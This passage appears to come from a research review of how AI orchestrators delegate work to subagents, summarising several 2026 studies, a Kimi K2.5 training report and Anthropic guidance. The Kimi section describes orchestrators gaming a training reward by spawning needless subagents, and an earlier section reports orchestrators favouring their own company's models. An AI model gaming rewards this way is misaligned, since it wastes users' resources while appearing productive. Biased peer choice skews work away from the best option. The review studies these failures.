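Choosing better peers made no measurable difference to average scores on any of the three suites, which isn't surprising given how rarely the models delegated. On GAIA, orchestrators with the lookup tool delegated 0.19 times per task. Even if 15% of those delegations went to a better peer than before, and each change turned a failure into a success, the average score would rise by only about three points.

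Some models' results differed a lot from the averages. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA when it could look up success rates, and its share of delegations to the best peer rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 4.5 points in the same condition. The researchers ran each condition only once.

Several orchestrators favoured models from their own company. GPT-5.5 chose them 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.85 times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.53 times and Gemini 3 Flash 1.48 times. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro figure is based on only 27 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google models less often than chance would predict. Orchestrators from other companies also sent much of their work to Google and Anthropic models, so Gemini 3 Flash may have chosen Google models for the same reasons they did, but that wouldn't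 explain GPT-5.5's preference for OpenAI models.

Gao and colleagues also estimated how well the orchestrators could have done with perfect delegation. They assumed that each orchestrator gave the whole task to the peer that was best at the task's main skill, and that this peer succeeded at its earlier rate for that skill.

| | Actual score | Estimated ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 26.9 points |
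| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15.3 points |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31.3 points |

These ceilings are optimistic because some of the success rates come from very few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's rate for following a company's policy, for example, comes from 11. If ten models each had a true success rate of 70% and attempted 11 tasks, the highest measured rate would average about 90%. Much of the gap between scores and ceilings also comes from weak orchestrators. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA and had a ceiling of 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% and had almost nothing to gain. A developer could get most of MiniMax's improvement without delegating, by using a stronger model from the start.

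Still, a model that fails most of its tasks and rarely asks a stronger one for help is underusing help. Overconfidence like that seen in models on long tasks would cause this, but so would a lack of practice with a tool for calling other models. The experiment didn't measure the orchestrators' estimates of their own success, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

### Rules based on the structure of the task

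*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for delegation based on the structure of the task rather than on ability. The paper represents a task as a graph in which an arrow connects each step to any later step that relies on it. An arrow is a bridge edge if removing it would split the graph in two. Because only one piece of information passes between the two parts, separate agents can do them without sharing everything they have read.

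Suppose a task has ten steps and each adds one page to the context. A single agent reads no earlier pages at the first step, one at the second, and so on up to nine at the last, for a total of 45. If a bridge edge connects the fifth step to the sixth, two agents can do five steps each. Each agent reads 10 pages of its own earlier work, and the second also reads one shared page at each of its five steps, for a total of 25. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a task at a bridge edge never increases this total. They assume that the whole course of the task is known in advance, and they leave out the instructions a real subagent would need.

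In practice, the agent has to predict where the bridges will be. The researchers' method, SAIGE, starts a subagent only at a predicted bridge and otherwise continues with one agent. They compared it with a single agent and three other multi-agent methods, all using the same model and at most four agents.

| | Single agent | Three other multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | | | |
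| Terminal tasks | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a code repository | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday assistant tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | | | |
| Terminal tasks | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a code repository | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday assistant tasks | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

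On both kinds of coding task, SAIGE did about as well as a single agent, and the other three methods did worse. Subagents helped much more with research and everyday tasks. Yuan and colleagues later examined the attempts and found fewer bridge edges in the coding tasks, where a step often relies on many earlier ones.

Some of SAIGE's gain may come from doing more work, since on research reports it wrote nearly three times as much text as the single agent while reading about the same amount. More agents didn't always help, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the everyday tasks rose from 62.5 with a limit of two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six. These tasks contain an average of 2.82 bridge edges, so cutting at every bridge would leave about four parts.

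To apply the rule, a model must predict how its work will unfold, but it doesn't need to know how likely it is to succeed. The rule therefore can't help the model identify a part that is easy to separate from the rest but too hard for the subagent.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used similar considerations to label 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation about them. Annotators wrote a delegation plan for each task, looking for work that could run in parallel and for reading that would otherwise fill the orchestrator's context. They judged that 89 tasks called for subagents and 77 didn't. The labels are the same for every model, and a "need" for delegation means that subagents should make the work more efficient, not that the orchestrator would fail without them.

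The table shows how often eight models failed to delegate on tasks that called for it, and how often they delegated on tasks that didn't. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's indices, compare delegating with working alone, and a value of 1 means no difference. The success column covers the tasks on which the model delegated, and the cost column covers only the delegated tasks that it completed.

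| | Missed delegation | Needless delegation | Relative success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 | 2.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 1.05 | 2.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
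| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 | 1.66 |

Missed delegation rises and needless delegation falls with each row down the table, so much of the difference between the models seems to be how readily they delegate. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 92% of the tasks that called for it and 94% of those that didn't, so by these labels it wasn't selective at all. Kimi K3 was more selective, delegating on about 50% of the tasks that called for it and about 17% of those that didn't. It was also the only model whose success rose while its cost fell.

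Changing the available subagents, like lowering the threshold for calling a tool, can replace one kind of error with another. With a few general-purpose subagents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to delegate in 52.8% of the cases where it was necessary and delegated in 9.0% of the cases where it wasn't. With specialised subagents, such as a financial analyst and a report writer, those rates were 16.8% and 57.1%. The total number of wrong decisions about whether to delegate hardly changed, going from 54 to 59 out of 166. Ding and colleagues recommend the specialised set, and the model's delegations did match the annotators' plans better with it.

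Following the labels almost perfectly didn't improve success either. When the researchers put the annotators' plan in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated correctly on nearly every task, but its success rate on the tasks where it delegated was about 2% lower than when it worked alone. On the delegated tasks it completed, it took 13% fewer steps, counting parallel work only once, but cost more than three times as much. The annotators had identified work that subagents could speed up, but these results don't suggest that the model needed subagents to do it.

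Ding and colleagues also compared all 1,328 pairs of attempts, one with subagents available and one without. Having subagents available helped in 625 pairs and hurt in 703. In 305 of the 625, the orchestrator didn't delegate, so the improvement came from a different prompt or from chance. In more than half of the cases where the orchestrator failed a task it had solved alone, a subagent's failure carried through to the final result.

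### Training an orchestrator

Training can also make a model delegate too rarely or too often. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, which trains an orchestrator to decide when to create subagents and what tasks to give them. Training doesn't change the subagents, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other tool result.

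Freezing the subagents makes it easier to assign credit. If an orchestrator and five subagents produce a wrong answer, the final reward doesn't indicate which one made the mistake, and some may have done their part correctly. If only the orchestrator learns, training at least doesn't penalise a subagent's good work. Freezing them also gives the orchestrator stable subagents to learn about, though the team starts with small ones and later switches to larger ones.

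The report describes two ways this training can fail. In serial collapse, the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. In spurious parallelism, it creates many subagents without dividing the task in a useful way, because creating them earns reward. The reward is

reward = λ₁ × reward for creating subagents + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + reward for the final result

The first term counteracts serial collapse, and the second counteracts spurious parallelism by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the final result earns reward. If the weights stayed above zero, an orchestrator could presumably keep earning extra reward by creating subagents for trivial subtasks.

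Serial collapse is an extreme form of tool underuse. The earlier formula for the push towards calling a tool suggests how it could happen. Suppose an untrained orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone but only 40% of the time with subagents, because it writes poor instructions. Training will then make delegation rarer. Once the orchestrator almost never delegates, it has little chance to learn to write better instructions, even though practice might have raised its success rate with subagents to 70%. Underuse can therefore persist even when the model's low estimate of its success with help was correct at the time.

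In spurious parallelism, a model creates needless subagents because it is rewarded for creating them. This resembles tool overuse but has a different cause. A model trained with an outcome-only reward can make needless tool calls because they don't lower its reward.

Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, which it measures in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

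Suppose a task requires 20 searches, which take an agent working alone 20 steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to divide the searches equally among four subagents, the task takes 1 + 5 = 6 critical steps. If one subagent gets 14 searches and the others get two each, it takes 1 + 14 = 15. Adding ten subagents that repeat the same searches to the equal split would leave the count at six, so this measure rewards a good division of labour but doesn't penalize wasted computation.

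Running more subagents at once does not necessarily save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once, on average, than any other model, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper attributes such differences to how well an orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work.

The training tasks are designed to favour delegation. They involve searching many sources, following several lines of reasoning or handling long documents, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts don't tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. The orchestrator can therefore learn to recognise large, divisible tasks without learning which subtasks it would get wrong.

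| | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, delegation also cut the time needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5. The subagents were also based on Kimi K2.5, so these gains can't be explained by their being more capable. On BrowseComp, much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the context clear. A single agent that discarded its context when it grew too long scored 74.9%, a gain of 14.3 points, compared with the 17.8 points gained by using subagents.

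*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, but notes that the public material isn't enough to reproduce the training. The training curves in *Kimi K2.5* show accuracy and parallelism rising together, but they don't establish how much each reward term contributed.

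### What Anthropic documents about its models

Anthropic's guides for developers describe how its models use tools and subagents, but don't give delegation rates. *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.6 has a strong tendency to use subagents, for example to explore code when a simple text search would be faster. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 tends to create fewer subagents by default, while *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models.

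Readiness to delegate apparently fell and then rose again across these three versions. We would expect a steady decline as models improved if delegation mainly reflected a lack of ability. Because this readiness varies between versions, developers can't keep the same instructions from one model to the next. A prompt that encouraged Opus 4.8 to use subagents could make Opus 5 use far too many.

The same is true of ordinary tools. Developers wrote instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" for models that called tools too rarely. Anthropic warns that these instructions make Opus 4.6 call tools too often, and recommends that developers say when a tool would be useful and drop emphatic language.

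A model's effort setting, which controls how much it thinks, can also affect how often it searches. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, at low effort, Fable 5.1 searches less often than Fable 5 and answers from memory more often. The guide suggests raising the effort level or adding an instruction to search for names in fast-moving fields even if they seem familiar, because partial knowledge can make an outdated answer sound authoritative. More searching helps catch facts that have changed since training, which the model's estimate of its own reliability doesn't reflect.

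Anthropic's criteria for using subagents are mostly about the structure of the work, and none concerns whether the model could do the work correctly by itself. Anthropic recommends subagents for tasks that can run in parallel, need a separate context or don't have to share information. It advises against them for simple tasks, edits to a single file and work in which later steps rely on earlier ones. These criteria are close to Yuan and colleagues' rule but don't use a graph.

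Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives context build-up as a reason to delegate. In a long coding session, every file the model reads stays in its context, which slows its responses and raises the cost. The post also suggests that users who want an unbiased assessment use a subagent that hasn't seen the conversation.

That suggestion doesn't apply equally to every model. Anthropic tells developers to remove instructions that make Opus 5 use a subagent to check its work, because Opus 5 already does this itself and the extra step uses more tokens without improving quality. This advice is about the orchestrator's own work and doesn't remove the need to check what a subagent returns, which was a common source of failure in Ding and colleagues' tests.

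For Opus 5, Anthropic recommends either explicit guidance about when to delegate or a hard limit on the number of subagents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lets developers limit how many subagents run at once and whether they can create their own subagents. A hard limit controls spending reliably, but it can block useful delegation as well as needless delegation.

Developers also have to decide what the orchestrator does while its subagents run. Anthropic reports that letting Fable 5.1 continue working during this time reduces the average completion time on coding tasks, with similar quality and cost. The model still often waits for its subagents, so the time savings come only from the sessions in which it continues working.

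A subagent can change even when the orchestrator doesn't. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes Explore, a subagent that searches and reads files but can't edit them. It used to run on Haiku, a small model, whatever model the user had chosen. Since version 2.1.198 it has used the same model as the main conversation, up to the level of Opus. An orchestrator that still expected Haiku's reliability would now underestimate Explore, even if it judged its own ability perfectly.
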